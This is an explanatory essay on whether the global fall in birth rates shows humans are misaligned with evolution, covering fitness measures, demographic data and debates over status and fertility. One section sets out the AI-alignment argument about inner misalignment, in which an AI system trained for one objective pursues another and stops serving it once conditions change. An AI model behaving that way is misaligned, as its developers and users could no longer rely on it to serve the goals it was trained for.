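# Does falling fertility show that humans are misaligned with evolution?

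## The question and the ideas it rests on

Over the past two hundred years, families in most parts of the world have become much smaller alongside economic development. People of different religions, languages and economic systems increasingly stop at around two children or fewer. In *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran (2016) ranks this convergence among the most striking in human history. On average, these people have more food, money and medicine than any earlier generation.

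Life-history theory, the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms divide time and energy between growth, survival and reproduction, predicts that an organism with more resources will have more offspring. The prediction does well in societies with high birth rates. In *Understanding variation in human fertility*, Sear, Lawson and colleagues (2016) point to a substantial body of work in which wealthier men and women in these societies had more children. Yet birth rates fell as industrialization gave households far more to spend, and today the populations with the least food to spare have the highest fertility. Colleran asks why any animal would reduce its fertility in a time of plenty.

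The puzzle belongs to biology and demography, but writers on AI alignment have also taken it up. Their field tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of them see small families as proof that a process can shape a mind for one objective and produce a mind that pursues others. Others point to the size of the human population and draw the opposite conclusion. Judging between them requires some demography and a clear understanding of what biologists mean by fitness.

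### How births fell

Demographers call the change the demographic transition and usually describe it in four stages. In the first, birth and death rates are both high, so the population stays small and steady. In the second, better health care and sanitation reduce deaths while births stay high, so the population grows. In the third, births fall too, though the population still grows quickly. In the fourth, low births balance low deaths. Sear and colleagues point out that this "theory" only describes the usual order of events and doesn't explain why births fall.

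The usual measure of fertility is the total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth at a given year's rate for women of that age. A generation just replaces itself when the TFR is at replacement level, which is about 2.1 where few people die young. Two of those births replace the mother and father, and the rest make up for children who die before they can become parents and for the slight surplus of boys among newborns. Replacement level is higher where more children die, and Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* estimates it at about 2.20 for the world as a whole. The world's TFR was almost 5 in 1950, according to Ritchie (2026), in *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level*, and is now so close to replacement level that researchers disagree about whether it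 is above or below.

A population can keep growing after its fertility drops below replacement, because the large generations born some decades ago are still having children and older people are living longer. That is why the UN (2024) could report falling birth rates and still expect the world population to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion some sixty years later. Small families and a very large population, which the two camps cite against each other, can therefore exist at the same time.

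Families before the transition were large, but far smaller than human biology permits, even without contraceptives. Sear and colleagues reproduce a comparison between 70 "natural-fertility" populations, in which couples do little to stop at a chosen number of children, and 70 populations in which couples do limit births. The first group averaged 6.1 children and the second 2.6. The natural-fertility populations also differed from one another by as much as 6.5 children, more than the gap between the two averages. Demographers put the physiological maximum at about 15 children, for a woman who starts as soon as she is able, never breastfeeds and continues until menopause.

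### What selection favours and what people want

Natural selection happens whenever individuals have partly genetic differences that affect how many descendants they leave. Genetic variants whose carriers leave more descendants become more common. Nobody directs the process, and it has no foresight. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, describes talk of evolution "trying" to do something as a kind of code for this process.

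Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016) stress in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* that what matters most in evolution is relative fitness, an individual's reproduction compared with everyone else's. A couple with three children increases its genetic share of a population if the average is two, but loses share if the average is six. For the same reason, selection does not stop when a country becomes rich and nearly all its babies survive. The naturalist David Attenborough has said that humans halted natural selection once they could rear 90 to 95 per cent of their babies, but selection can still act on differences in how many children people have.

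Counting only a person's own children misses the copies of that person's genes that other relatives carry. Inclusive fitness counts the copies a person spreads both by having children and by helping kin, with distant kin counting for less. Biologists developed the theory partly to explain why animals help others to their own detriment, as a participant in the online dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution* remarks. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a niece or nephew carries a quarter of an aunt's. So a childless woman whose help keeps alive two of her sister's children, who would otherwise have died, has done as much for her genes as if she had raised one child of her own (2 × ¼ = ½). Her case is a reason for caution about treating every childless person as an evolutionary failure.

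Natural selection can favour a trait without anyone wanting descendants. Animals that felt hunger and acted on it stayed nourished, lived longer and left more young, so the capacity for hunger spread, even though a hungry animal just wants food. Biologists distinguish two kinds of explanation here. A proximate explanation of eating describes the mechanism, such as hormones, taste and the discomfort of an empty stomach. An ultimate explanation describes why animals with that mechanism out-reproduced those without it.

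For most of the human past, satisfying hunger and getting nourishment were nearly the same thing. In a modern supermarket, the same appetite can lead a person to fill up on sweet and fatty food that damages health. Dynomight scores how well old drives still work, using numbers he admits are invented, and gives the physiological ones 9.5 out of 10 because people remain extremely keen not to starve, though most do not eat well. Hunger is a proxy motive for reproduction, meaning a drive that led to descendants in past conditions without aiming at them. Sexual desire is another, and contraception allows people to satisfy it and have no children at all. Evolutionary psychologists call such creatures "adaptation-executors, not fitness-maximizers," a phrase repeated by a commenter on the essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*.

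### The argument and the reply

The alignment argument applies this picture to machine learning. A training procedure searches for settings of a modern AI model that score well on some objective, so developers do not program each one by hand. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the objective a system is trained on from the objective, if any, that the system itself pursues, and uses evolution to illustrate the difference. Natural selection is the optimizer, and its objective is, to a first approximation, inclusive fitness. It produced humans, whose brains can make plans, but those plans serve other ends, since people rarely care how common their gene variants are. Pursuing those ends produced plenty of descendants under the old conditions. Under new ones people can get what they want without having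 children, and contraception is the usual evidence that they do. This is inner misalignment, in which a system trained or selected for one objective ends up pursuing another. The worry is that an AI system could likewise perform well in training but stop serving the training objective when circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues called a decision not to have children a "possible example" and added in a footnote that they did not expect the analogy to live up to intense scrutiny.

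The reply is that if evolutionary success means making copies of genes, humans, with their planning brains, have succeeded on an enormous scale. The population has grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion, an expansion without parallel among large-bodied organisms, as *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) acknowledges while arguing that intelligence may be a poor long-term strategy. On this view, it hardly matters that people use condoms or never think about their genes, because their genes were copied anyway. One essay discussed in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* even presents humans as a great alignment success.

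### Three claims that the debate runs together

The two sides are often defending different statements, and both can be right about their own. Three claims need separating:

- (a) Humans do not consciously aim at fitness.
- (b) Human behaviour no longer maximizes fitness.
- (c) The human outcome has served selection's objective badly.

Claim (a) is about minds, so the evidence for it has to come from what people want and how they decide. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* gives a thought experiment. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that would serve your genes better. A creature that aimed at fitness would accept, but most people presumably would not. The thought experiment may prove little, but (a) has hardly any opponents anyway. Stulp and colleagues observe that people don't look five generations ahead when they decide about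 children, and couldn't if they tried. Evolutionary psychologists and most behavioural ecologists (who study how behaviour contributes to survival and reproduction) have disagreed for decades about the value of counting babies in modern societies, but they agree that no organism has a general-purpose mechanism for maximizing fitness.

That agreement also limits what claim (a) can show, because the claim is equally true of a farmer's wife with ten children in 1700, a childless couple today and an oak tree. Humans may be different because they plan, and a planner whose goals differ from fitness can find new ways to reach those goals without reproducing. Whether people have done this in ways that lowered their fitness is a question about behaviour, which is the subject of claim (b).

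Only records of births, preferably over several generations, can settle (b). Stulp and colleagues criticise much work in evolutionary psychology for assuming that modern behaviour is poorly suited to modern conditions while seldom measuring fertility. Without such measurements, they write, the idea is "simply an unsupported assumption". Having few children does not prove a mismatch by itself, because parents of two could end up with more great-grandchildren than parents of six if the two children are healthier or richer and so more likely to have families of their own.

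The word "maximizes" also needs a standard of comparison. Dynomight sets a very high one, arguing that anyone who really wanted to spread their genes today would put everything else aside and donate sperm or eggs, like a Dutch man who may have 1,000 biological children. Nearly everyone fails by that standard. Under a lower standard, the question is whether people would leave more descendants in the long run if they had one or two more children, and this is the version that birth records can test.

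The words "no longer" also imply that people once maximized fitness. Sear and colleagues report doubts about this. The few direct tests in natural-fertility populations found that the women with the most children had the highest fitness, which suggests that most women, who had fewer, fell short of the maximum. The researchers may have measured fitness over too short a time, or taken too little account of differences in the women's health and circumstances. But if the finding holds, modern small families have widened a gap that already existed.

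Claim (c) is a judgment that depends on what one takes selection's objective to be, and that objective is not specified anywhere. The essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that even the common phrase "optimized for fitness" is technically incorrect shorthand. If the objective is nonetheless taken to be a large number of gene copies, eight billion people are strong evidence against (c). If it is instead a growing share of the gene pool for some variants over others, the headcount is no evidence either way, because the shares add up to one whatever the population size. Klotz makes a related point about whole species, which biologists could rank by persistence, geographic range or biomass, and says the choice among these is not neutral.

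Contraception therefore bears on (a) and, together with birth records, on (b). Population size bears on (c) under some measures, but not on what people aim at. Someone who accepts (a) can still reject (b) by holding that small families lead to more descendants in later generations. They can also accept (b) but reject (c) by holding that people have done very well despite falling short of the maximum.

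Testing the claims starts with choosing a measure, because the answers to (b) and (c) can change with it. The explanations of small families come later, and more than one can be right. Colleran suggests that the origin, spread and persistence of low fertility may have different causes.

1. What should count as reproductive success: children, grandchildren or later descendants?
2. How far have births fallen, and who has the fewest children?
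3. Do parents face a real choice between having more children and investing more in each?
4. Do small families leave more descendants later on? Claim (b) depends on this more than on anything else.
5. Do old motives, such as sexual desire and the wish for status, misfire in modern conditions?
6. How many children do people want, and do they have fewer than that? The answer bears on (a), and on whether weak desire or some obstacle keeps families small.
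7. Do small families spread because people copy one another?
8. Is selection now raising fertility again, by favouring whatever inherited traits lead some people to have more children?
9. Do eight billion people prove success, as the opponents of (c) believe?
10. What can the answers say about aligning AI, given how far a training procedure differs from natural selection?

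## Choosing a measure of reproductive success

According to *What is the best fitness measure in wild populations?*, biologists have not agreed on one mathematical definition of fitness that suits every kind of population, so researchers use whatever proxy they can count. The same family can do badly on one proxy and well on another.

### From births to gene shares

The simplest measure is the number of children a person has, which biologists call lifetime reproductive success. Researchers can calculate it from a register of births. It also keeps a parent's performance separate from the children's, which helps researchers who want to know how strongly selection acts on a trait. But it counts a baby who dies in its first week the same as one who grows up and has ten children. Researchers can instead count only the children who reach adulthood, or they can count grandchildren. A grandchild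 exists only if a child survived, found a partner and reproduced, so this count reflects most of what can go wrong between a child's birth and reproduction. But it requires records of two generations, and families tend to drop out of the records when children move away.

A fuller method weights each of a person's living descendants by relatedness multiplied by the reproduction still expected of that descendant. Relatedness halves with each generation, from a half for a child to an eighth for a great-grandchild. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, credit the geneticist R. A. Fisher with seeing that each birth should count in proportion to its chances of surviving and reproducing, a quantity known as reproductive value. Suppose a woman of 65 has a daughter of 45, a son of 25 and two grandchildren of about 20 by her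 daughter, and that the son and the grandchildren have no children yet but can expect two each. The son's weight is ½ × 2 = 1. The daughter's weight is zero because she will have no more children, but each of her children has a weight of ¼ × 2 = ½, so together they count as much as the son.

Two further measures describe whole populations. One is a gene variant's share of the gene pool, which is the fraction of all copies of that gene, in everyone alive, that are that variant. The other is headcount, the number of living members of the species. Share is closest to what selection changes. Headcount is easier to look up and tracks the total number of gene copies, but it can double without any variant's share increasing.

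Where records reach back far enough, researchers can check how well the simple counts predict gene share. Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023), in *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, did this for Linthal and Elm, two Swiss parishes whose genealogies cover four centuries and about 45,000 people. For people born between 1575 and 1735, they estimated how much each had contributed to the parish's gene pool in 1990, some ten generations later. They counted each living descendant in the parish as a fraction that halved with every generation (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and so on), then divided the sum by the parish population. A person's share fluctuated in the early generations but settled after about eight, so the 1990 figure is a fair guide to the long run.

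Among the 2,230 people with complete enough records, lifespan explained 13 per cent of the differences in long-run share, the number of births 28 per cent, the number of children who reached adulthood 32 per cent and the number of grandchildren 57 per cent. Young and colleagues note that these figures broadly match results over four generations in nineteenth-century Sweden. The number of grandchildren has a built-in advantage because grandchildren are a generation closer to 1990. More surprisingly, leaving out the children who died made little difference. This may be because parents who lost a baby often had another soon afterwards and ended up with about as many surviving children.

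Births were therefore an imprecise guide, but not a consistently biased one. If being in a large family had worsened each child's prospects, those children would have left smaller shares each, but they left slightly larger ones. Counting only descendants in the parish does distort the results, because a family that moved to Zurich and prospered there counted as extinct. Some 70 per cent of people had no descendants in the parish by 1990, but typically two-fifths of the descendants who failed to carry on a line there had moved away.

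The number of births is a more misleading measure when family size affects the children's prospects. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, followed 437 Finnish women born between 1709 and 1815, their 2,888 children and their 6,470 grandchildren. In landless families, the more children a woman had, the smaller the proportion who survived to have children of their own, and each birth brought her fewer grandchildren. In landowning families that proportion fell too, but the children of large families who did become parents had more children themselves, which made up for the loss. Counting only births would therefore have missed the disadvantage of large families among the landless, and counting only surviving children would have shown one among landowners that disappeared in the next generation.

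Family size alone can be a misleading measure of fitness because it covers only one generation and leaves out what became of the children. For rich countries today, relying on it would rule out in advance the evolutionary defence of small families, which is that their children do better. A count of children is enough to test claim (b), that human behaviour no longer maximizes fitness, only where someone has shown that children from large and small families go on to reproduce about equally.

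### When the timing of births matters

None of these personal counts registers when the children arrive, which matters in any population that is growing or shrinking. The yearly growth rate of a family line is

r = ln(R₀)/T

where R₀ is the average number of daughters a newborn girl will go on to have, allowing for the risk that she dies young, T is the length of a generation in years, and ln is the natural logarithm. If R₀ is 2 and T is 30, the line grows by 0.693/30, or about 2.3 per cent a year. If the women have the same two daughters at 20, it grows by about 3.5 per cent.

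Suppose two lines start with eight newborn girls each. Women in the early line give birth at 20, and women in the late line give birth at 30. The table shows the size of the newest generation after 60 years, first with two daughters per woman and then with one daughter for every two women.

| | Start | Growing (R₀ = 2) | Shrinking (R₀ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early line | 8 | 64 | 1 |
| Late line | 8 | 32 | 2 |
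| Both lines | 16 | 96 | 3 |
| Late line's share | 50% | 33% | 67% |

In either case, women in the two lines have the same average number of children and grandchildren, so the lines are equal by those measures. But the early line goes through three generations in the 60 years, and the late line only two. The early line therefore doubles three times instead of twice when the lines are growing, but when they are shrinking it halves three times instead of twice, so its shorter generations make it decline faster.

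The timing of births can matter more than their number. Suppose the women in one line each have three daughters at 36, and the women in another each have two at 20. A founder of the first line has more daughters and more granddaughters (nine against four), but after 180 years she has 3⁵ = 243 descendants in the newest generation, while a founder of the second has 2⁹ = 512. Biologists can also calculate a growth rate for a single animal. *Different proxies, different stories?*, a study of bighorn sheep, describes it as the rate at which a population consisting only of that animal would grow, given when it reproduced and how long it survived.

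Sear and colleagues put the average age at which women in the European Union had their first child at 29 in 2016, compared with probably the late teens through most of human history. This delay alone would slow the growth of a growing lineage. In a lineage below replacement it slows the decline, provided that women who start late have as many children as they would have had anyway, which is often not the case.

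The table also shows that headcount and gene share can move in opposite directions. In the growing case, the late line quadruples but drops from half of the population to a third. In the shrinking case, it loses three-quarters of its members but ends up with two-thirds of the population. Anyone judging by headcount would call the first outcome a success and the second a failure, although selection disfavours late births in the first and favours them in the second. People who make this mistake usually cite a total without mentioning which families or variants gained on others.

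### The best family size is not the largest

A test of claim (b) also needs a target, which is not the largest number of children a body can produce. The ornithologist David Lack explained why in the 1940s by studying clutches, the sets of eggs that birds lay. He argued that selection acts on individuals, against the usual view that species with high death rates lay large clutches because the species needs them to survive. The descendants of birds that raise more young will soon outnumber those of birds that raise fewer, whatever would be good for the species. But parents can find only so much food, so beyond some point extra eggs mean fewer surviving young.

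In a hypothetical bird species, 90 per cent of chicks survive in a nest of four, 75 per cent in a nest of six, half in a nest of eight and 30 per cent in a nest of ten. The parents then raise 3.6, 4.5, 4 and 3 young on average. Selection favours laying six eggs, although the birds could lay ten and chicks survive best in nests of four. The best number of eggs also depends on the food supply. Gillespie and colleagues cite work on humans in which twins raised their mother's fitness only where resources were abundant and fairly constant.

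Lack tested the idea by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. If parents already lay the best number of eggs, nests with chicks added or removed should produce fewer survivors than untouched ones. Biologists have since run such experiments on many birds and on some reptiles, insects and mammals. Untouched nests did best in some studies, as Lack predicted, but enlarged or even reduced nests did best in others.

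Repeated breeding explains some of the exceptions. Lack's model covers a single clutch, but a kestrel can breed again next year if it survives. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder describe experiments in which kestrels with enlarged broods raised more young that season but were more likely to die afterwards, so they raised fewer over their lifetimes. The same reasoning applies more strongly to women, who usually have one baby at a time over some twenty years. Each pregnancy can kill the mother, and her death endangers the children she already has.

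Risk can also lower the optimal number of children. Suppose one kind of parent raises nine children in a good generation and one in a famine, while another always raises four. The first averages five children, but numbers multiply from one generation to the next, so after one good generation and one famine the first line has 9 × 1 = 9 descendants and the second has 4 × 4 = 16. The right average here is the geometric mean, the square root of each product, which is 3 for the first line and 4 for the second. Giving up some average success for steadier success is called bet-hedging. It is an advantage when a disaster hits a whole line at once, as a famine does. Accidents that strike nests separately mostly average out, and *Multitasking and the evolution of optimal clutch size in fluctuating environments* reports that theorists expect spreading such risks to be an advantage only in restricted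 conditions, such as small populations.

The last complication is how an animal arrives at the best number of offspring. Birds and humans both respond to cues, such as body fat or available food, that were correlated with fitness in the past. Behaviour guided by these cues is often somewhat off the optimum even in familiar conditions. It can be far off when conditions change faster than selection can adjust the response, which biologists call evolutionary mismatch or adaptive lag. Under Lack's approach we should therefore expect some departure from the optimum, and a departure is informative only if we know how large it is.

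The Hutterites show how far apart optimum and maximum fertility can be. They are an Anabaptist community that moved from Europe to North America in the late nineteenth century and lives in largely isolated colonies. They oppose contraception, and Sear and colleagues report that in the early twentieth century their married women had an average of almost 11 children each, the highest figure on record for any population. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* gives around 10 for women born up to the early 1900s. Demographers trust the figures because colony preachers checked the family records, and one research team added interviews to get complete birth histories for 562 families. *Amish fertility in the United States* gives a slightly higher 2025 estimate of 11.2 for one group of Amish farmers, but that is a rate for married women, and women who marry at 20 or 25 end up with fewer children.

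*The Global Decline in Human Fertility* reports that present-day hunter-gatherers average 4.7 children. It attributes the Hutterites' large families to the absence of contraception, disease and the long breastfeeding that delays the next pregnancy elsewhere. A mother who has to carry her infant while she gathers food could well end up with fewer surviving children if she gave birth as often as Hutterite women do. The Hutterite figure of ten children is evidence of what women's bodies can do in good conditions, but it would be a mistake to treat it as what selection favours everywhere. By that standard, nearly everyone who has ever lived would be an evolutionary failure, including mothers of six in populations without birth control.

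### What large families gained before the transition

The optimum before the transition was nevertheless high. The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones found that more children died when births were closely spaced among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa. But later studies of hunter-gatherers, including the !Kung, found no sign that women with more births over a lifetime lost a larger proportion of their children. Among farmers, researchers did find higher death rates in larger families, but the extra births more than made up for the deaths. For example, if 70 per cent of children survive in families of six and 55 per cent in families of nine, the larger families end up with about five survivors on average and the smaller ones with about four. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder knew of only one study in which the women with the most births had fewer surviving children than women with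 somewhat fewer births.

A likely reason is that parents could do little about many of the deaths. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* lists heavy exposure to disease, poor sanitation, crop failure and violence among the causes. Once a child has basic care, further attention does little against such dangers, so another birth adds more to the expected number of survivors. Parents would have gained a great deal from any care that did work, because human fitness is most sensitive to the chances of surviving to reproductive age (Jones 2009, *The Force of Selection on the Human Life Cycle*). African survey data fit this explanation, since the number of siblings makes a relatively larger difference to a child's chances of survival where fewer children die overall.

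These studies are observational, so they are subject to two opposing biases. Healthier and richer women can have more children and also look after them better, which hides the harm that a large family can do to children's survival. A poor woman who had as many children might lose far more of them. But parents who lose children often have more to replace them, which makes large families look deadlier than they are. Gillespie and colleagues partly addressed the first bias by separating rich women from poor. Among landless Finnish women, further births began to add fewer grandchildren after about the seventh, close to the average of 6.6 births for all the women in the study. This is some evidence that poor women stopped near the point where each further birth added fewer grandchildren, although it still added some.

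Lynch (2016), in *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, used a genealogy covering two centuries and found that each additional sibling shortened people's lives on average and reduced their fitness. In the Swiss parishes, by contrast, the children of large families did slightly better. But a larger family can give parents more grandchildren even if each child has fewer children. Five children who have 2.4 children each give their parents 12 grandchildren, and six who have 2.2 each give them about 13.

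Jones and Bliege Bird (2013), in *The marginal valuation of fertility*, suspect that the way researchers calculate fitness explains why they seldom find the intermediate optimum that theory predicts. Jones and Bliege Bird point out that counting lifetime births implies that women are indifferent to risk and to when births happen. In a growing population, a tenth child born when the mother is past 40 adds less to her line than a child born when she was 20. But if the population grows by half a per cent a year, a birth loses only about 10 per cent of its value by coming twenty years later, which cannot by itself bring an optimum of seven or more births down to two. Allowing for risk could lower the optimum further, by an amount that depends on how often disasters struck whole families at once.

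## Measuring the fall in births and who has the fewest children

The shift toward two-child families began in France, where married women were already having fewer children in the first decades of the nineteenth century, without modern contraceptives. Most of Europe followed two generations later. Researchers on the Princeton European Fertility Project reconstructed births from censuses and registers, and dated the start of each country's decline to when married women's fertility had fallen by a tenth and did not recover. By that rule, the decline began in Belgium in 1882, Germany in 1890, England and Sweden in 1892, Italy in 1911 and Spain in 1918. England was industrial when its decline began and Spain was still mostly rural, so wealth alone does not explain the timing.

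In the United States, births began to fall around 1800, when white women had about seven children on average. By 1900 they had about three and a half. Birth rates in several Western countries dropped below replacement level in the 1930s and recovered in the baby boom after the Second World War, when the American TFR reached about 3.7. They then fell again, and by the late 1970s most of Western Europe and North America was below replacement level. A few countries have since climbed back to about 2.1, but only briefly.

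Fertility in Asia and Latin America began to fall later but fell faster. In 1955 the TFR was 5.85 in Asia and 5.83 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and births began to fall in most of the larger countries there in the 1960s or 1970s. By 2025 the figures were 1.87 and 1.78, according to Intelpoint's *While Africa's total fertility rate remains the highest in 2025*. The decline began last in sub-Saharan Africa, where the TFR was 6.58 in 1960 and still rising in 1967, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Table Data* on the region.

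The fall in births overstates the fall in reproductive success, because a much larger share of children now survive. Around 1950, the world's TFR was almost 5, but more than a fifth of children died before their fifth birthday, so the average woman had a little under four children who survived to age five. Today fewer than 4 per cent die that young, and the average woman has 2.2 births and about 2.1 surviving children. Since 1950, births per woman have fallen by more than half and surviving children per woman by somewhat less than half.

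### The newest figures

The standard source for international comparisons is the UN's *World Population Prospects*, which usually comes out every two years. The edition due in July 2026 has been delayed to 2027, partly because of aid cuts, according to The Overpopulation Project's *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026). The 2024 edition is still the latest, and its figures from 2024 onwards are projections. Visic's *Fertility Rate by Country, 2026* lists these figures by country, and Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* uses the same edition. Chamie's *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (2026) gives a newer US figure, and the Italian figure comes from Istat, the national statistics office. The African figure is the World Bank's, from the St. Louis Fed's *Fertility Rate, Total for Developing Countries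 in Sub-Saharan Africa*. It covers the region's poorer countries, which are nearly all of it, and relies mostly on UN estimates, so it is not an independent count.

| | Children per woman (TFR) | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2.23 | 2026 | UN projection, from Visic |
| South Korea | 0.76 | 2026 | UN projection, from Visic |
| China | about 1 | mid-2020s | UN, from Our World in Data |
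| Italy | 1.18 | 2024 | Istat |
| United States | about 1.6 | 2025 | Chamie |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.31 | 2024 | World Bank, from St. Louis Fed |

South Korea has the lowest fertility rate of any country in the UN's projections, and Chad has the highest, at 5.84. The Korean projection is close to the national figures of 0.72 for 2023 and 0.75 for 2024. The UN's projection for China is probably too high. The UN expected 6.2 births per 1,000 people there in 2025, but the actual number was 5.6, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). That is about a tenth fewer, which suggests a TFR nearer 0.9.

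The UN's world figure may be slightly high as well. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, argue that the UN has not yet caught up with recent declines in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. Qazinform reports that they used the latest birth registrations to put the world's TFR at 2.19 at most, just under their estimate of world replacement level. They acknowledge that this difference is within measurement error, and their case rests more on the trend. They found long-term declines in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they examined, with no clear sign of levelling off. The UN has also lowered its own projection of the world's population in 2100, from 11.21 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in the 2024 edition. If current trends continue, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056,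 almost three decades earlier and more than a billion lower than the peak the UN projects.

About seven in ten people live in a country at or below replacement level. Axios' *Historic first* (2026), an analysis of U.S. Census Bureau data, gives 71 per cent for 2023, up from 45 per cent in 2013. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries* (2026) cites a UN figure of about 68 per cent, spread over 131 of 237 countries and areas. India accounts for most of the rise since 2013. It has more than a sixth of the world's people, and all of them were added to the total when its TFR slipped below 2.1 during that decade, although typical family size there had changed only a little.

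Many of these countries will keep growing for decades because their populations are young. The Population Reference Bureau counts 121 countries and territories at or below the line and expects 58 of them to have more people in 2050 than now, according to the Kazakh news report *Әлем қартайып бара ма?* on Baq.kz. About a quarter of the people in India, Mexico, Nepal and the Philippines are under 15.

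Very low fertility is also no longer confined to rich countries. Mexico's TFR in 2025 was 1.51, Iran's was 1.35, Colombia's was 1.01 and Thailand's was only 0.87, so all four were below the United States. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that Singapore's was also 0.87, down from 1.24 a decade earlier. Singapore's average income is more than ten times Thailand's. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that most of the recent fall comes from low- and middle-income countries and from poorer and less educated women. The usual statement of the puzzle, that people have few children although they could afford more, therefore describes Singapore better than Thailand.

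Forecasters do not expect a return to larger families in this century. Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) cites a projection that the world's TFR will be about 1.8 in 2100, and notes that the rate has so far stayed low in countries where it has dropped to 1.5 or less. Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation project that more than 97 per cent of countries and territories will be below replacement level by 2100, BioEdge reports. These projections do not address whether selection could eventually push births up again.

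### Fewer births or later births

The TFR adds up the birth rates of women of about 35 different ages in a single year, so a TFR of 0.76 does not mean that South Korean women will end up with 0.76 children each. Completed fertility is the average number of children that an actual birth cohort of women have had by the end of their fertile years. It matters more for reproductive success, but it can't be measured until those years are over. Women born in 1980 turned 45 in 2025, and demographers will have to wait about twenty years to count the children of women who are 25 now.

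The two measures give different results when women change the age at which they have children. Suppose that every woman in a country has two children, one at 25 and one at 30. Then women born in 1976 or later have theirs at 30 and 35 instead. The table gives the average number of births at each age.

| Years | At 25 | At 30 | At 35 | TFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2001–2010 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
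| From 2011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Women who turn 25 in 2001 are the first to wait until 30 to have their first child, so births at 25 stop that year. Until 2006, the 30-year-olds are women from the older group, who are having their second child. From 2006, the 30-year-olds are women who waited, and they are having their first. They begin having their second at 35 in 2011. The total fertility rate (TFR) halves for ten years and then recovers, although every woman in the country has two children over her lifetime.

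Real delays are more gradual, and Bongaarts and Feeney (1998), in *On the Quantum and Tempo of Fertility*, proposed a correction for them:

adjusted TFR = TFR / (1 − r)

where r is the number of years by which mothers' average age at birth rises in one calendar year. If the average age rises by a tenth of a year annually, a TFR of 1.8 becomes 1.8/0.9 = 2.0. Bongaarts and Feeney apply the formula to first, second and later births separately, but a rough version for all births together is enough to show the size of the effect. The average age of American mothers at birth rose from 28.7 in 2016 to 29.6 in 2023, or about 0.13 years annually. At that pace a TFR of 1.6 corresponds to about 1.8.

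So postponement may account for perhaps half of the gap between the American rate and replacement level, but it cannot account for most of the gap in South Korea. For a TFR of 0.76 to be consistent with a completed fertility of 2.1, mothers' average age at childbirth would have to rise by almost eight months every year, or more than six years in a decade. The correction also tends to overstate the effect of postponement, because it assumes that women will eventually have all the children they put off. Some will have separated from their partners by then or will no longer be able to conceive.

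Sweden is a clear example of how the TFR can mislead. Its TFR fell from about 2.1 in 1990 to about 1.5 in 1999, but completed fertility hardly changed among Swedes who were of childbearing age at the time. Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, treats completed fertility as stable for everyone born between 1940 and 1970. Much of the drop came from changes in when people had children, and those changes partly followed the economy and parental leave rules.

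### Vining's problem

Selection acts on relative fitness, so a low national fertility rate need not be an evolutionary puzzle in itself. Who has the fewest children is a more awkward question for evolutionary theory.

*Social versus Reproductive Success* (1986), by the demographer Daniel Vining, argued that people of high social status in modern populations tended to have fewer children than everyone else. This contradicted a basic assumption of sociobiology, the study of social behaviour in evolutionary terms, that individuals use favourable circumstances to increase their genetic share of the next generation. Vining called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. If he was right, people were working hard for wealth and position but reproducing less than others once they had them.

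Much of the history of the twentieth century supports him. Richer people in high-fertility societies tended to have more children, a pattern that was clearer for surviving children than for births. This began to reverse during the demographic transition, when high-status groups were the first to have smaller families. Kolk's review of the literature finds that in most rich countries, people with higher incomes then tended to have fewer children for the rest of the century, and that the negative relation was even stronger for education. The main exceptions were periods when births were rising, such as the baby boom.

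Critics replied that Vining had combined groups that behave differently. *Cultural and Reproductive Success in Industrial Societies* (Pérusse, 1993) reports a survey of more than 400 men in Quebec. High-status men did not have more children, but they reported more sex with more partners. From their answers, Pérusse estimated that they would have fathered more children without contraception. This finding is about motives and does not contradict Vining's point about actual children.

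In *Sex, Status, and Reproductive Success in the Contemporary United States*, Hopcroft (2006) compared the number of children men and women had at different incomes. In a 1994 national survey, men with high incomes had more biological children than either men with low incomes or women with high incomes. Combining the sexes, or using household income, can hide a positive relation between income and number of children among men behind a negative one among women. The relation among women may be negative partly because having children reduces a mother's earnings.

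The other group to separate is people with no children. Suppose ten poor men include four who are childless and six who have three children each, while ten rich men include one who is childless and nine who have two each. Both groups have 18 children. A researcher who looks only at fathers will find three children per poor man and two per rich man, and conclude that wealth reduces fertility. Early studies of intelligence and family size made a similar mistake by comparing the test scores of children from large and small families, which left out childless adults. Kolk and Barclay (2020), in *Do income and marriage mediate the relationship between cognitive ability and fertility?*, describe how Higgins, Reed and Reed repeated the analysis in 1962 using the parents, including childless adults, and found almost no relation. Many of the earlier researchers had feared that less able people were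 outbreeding the rest, a fear linked to eugenics, so the omission favoured what they already believed.

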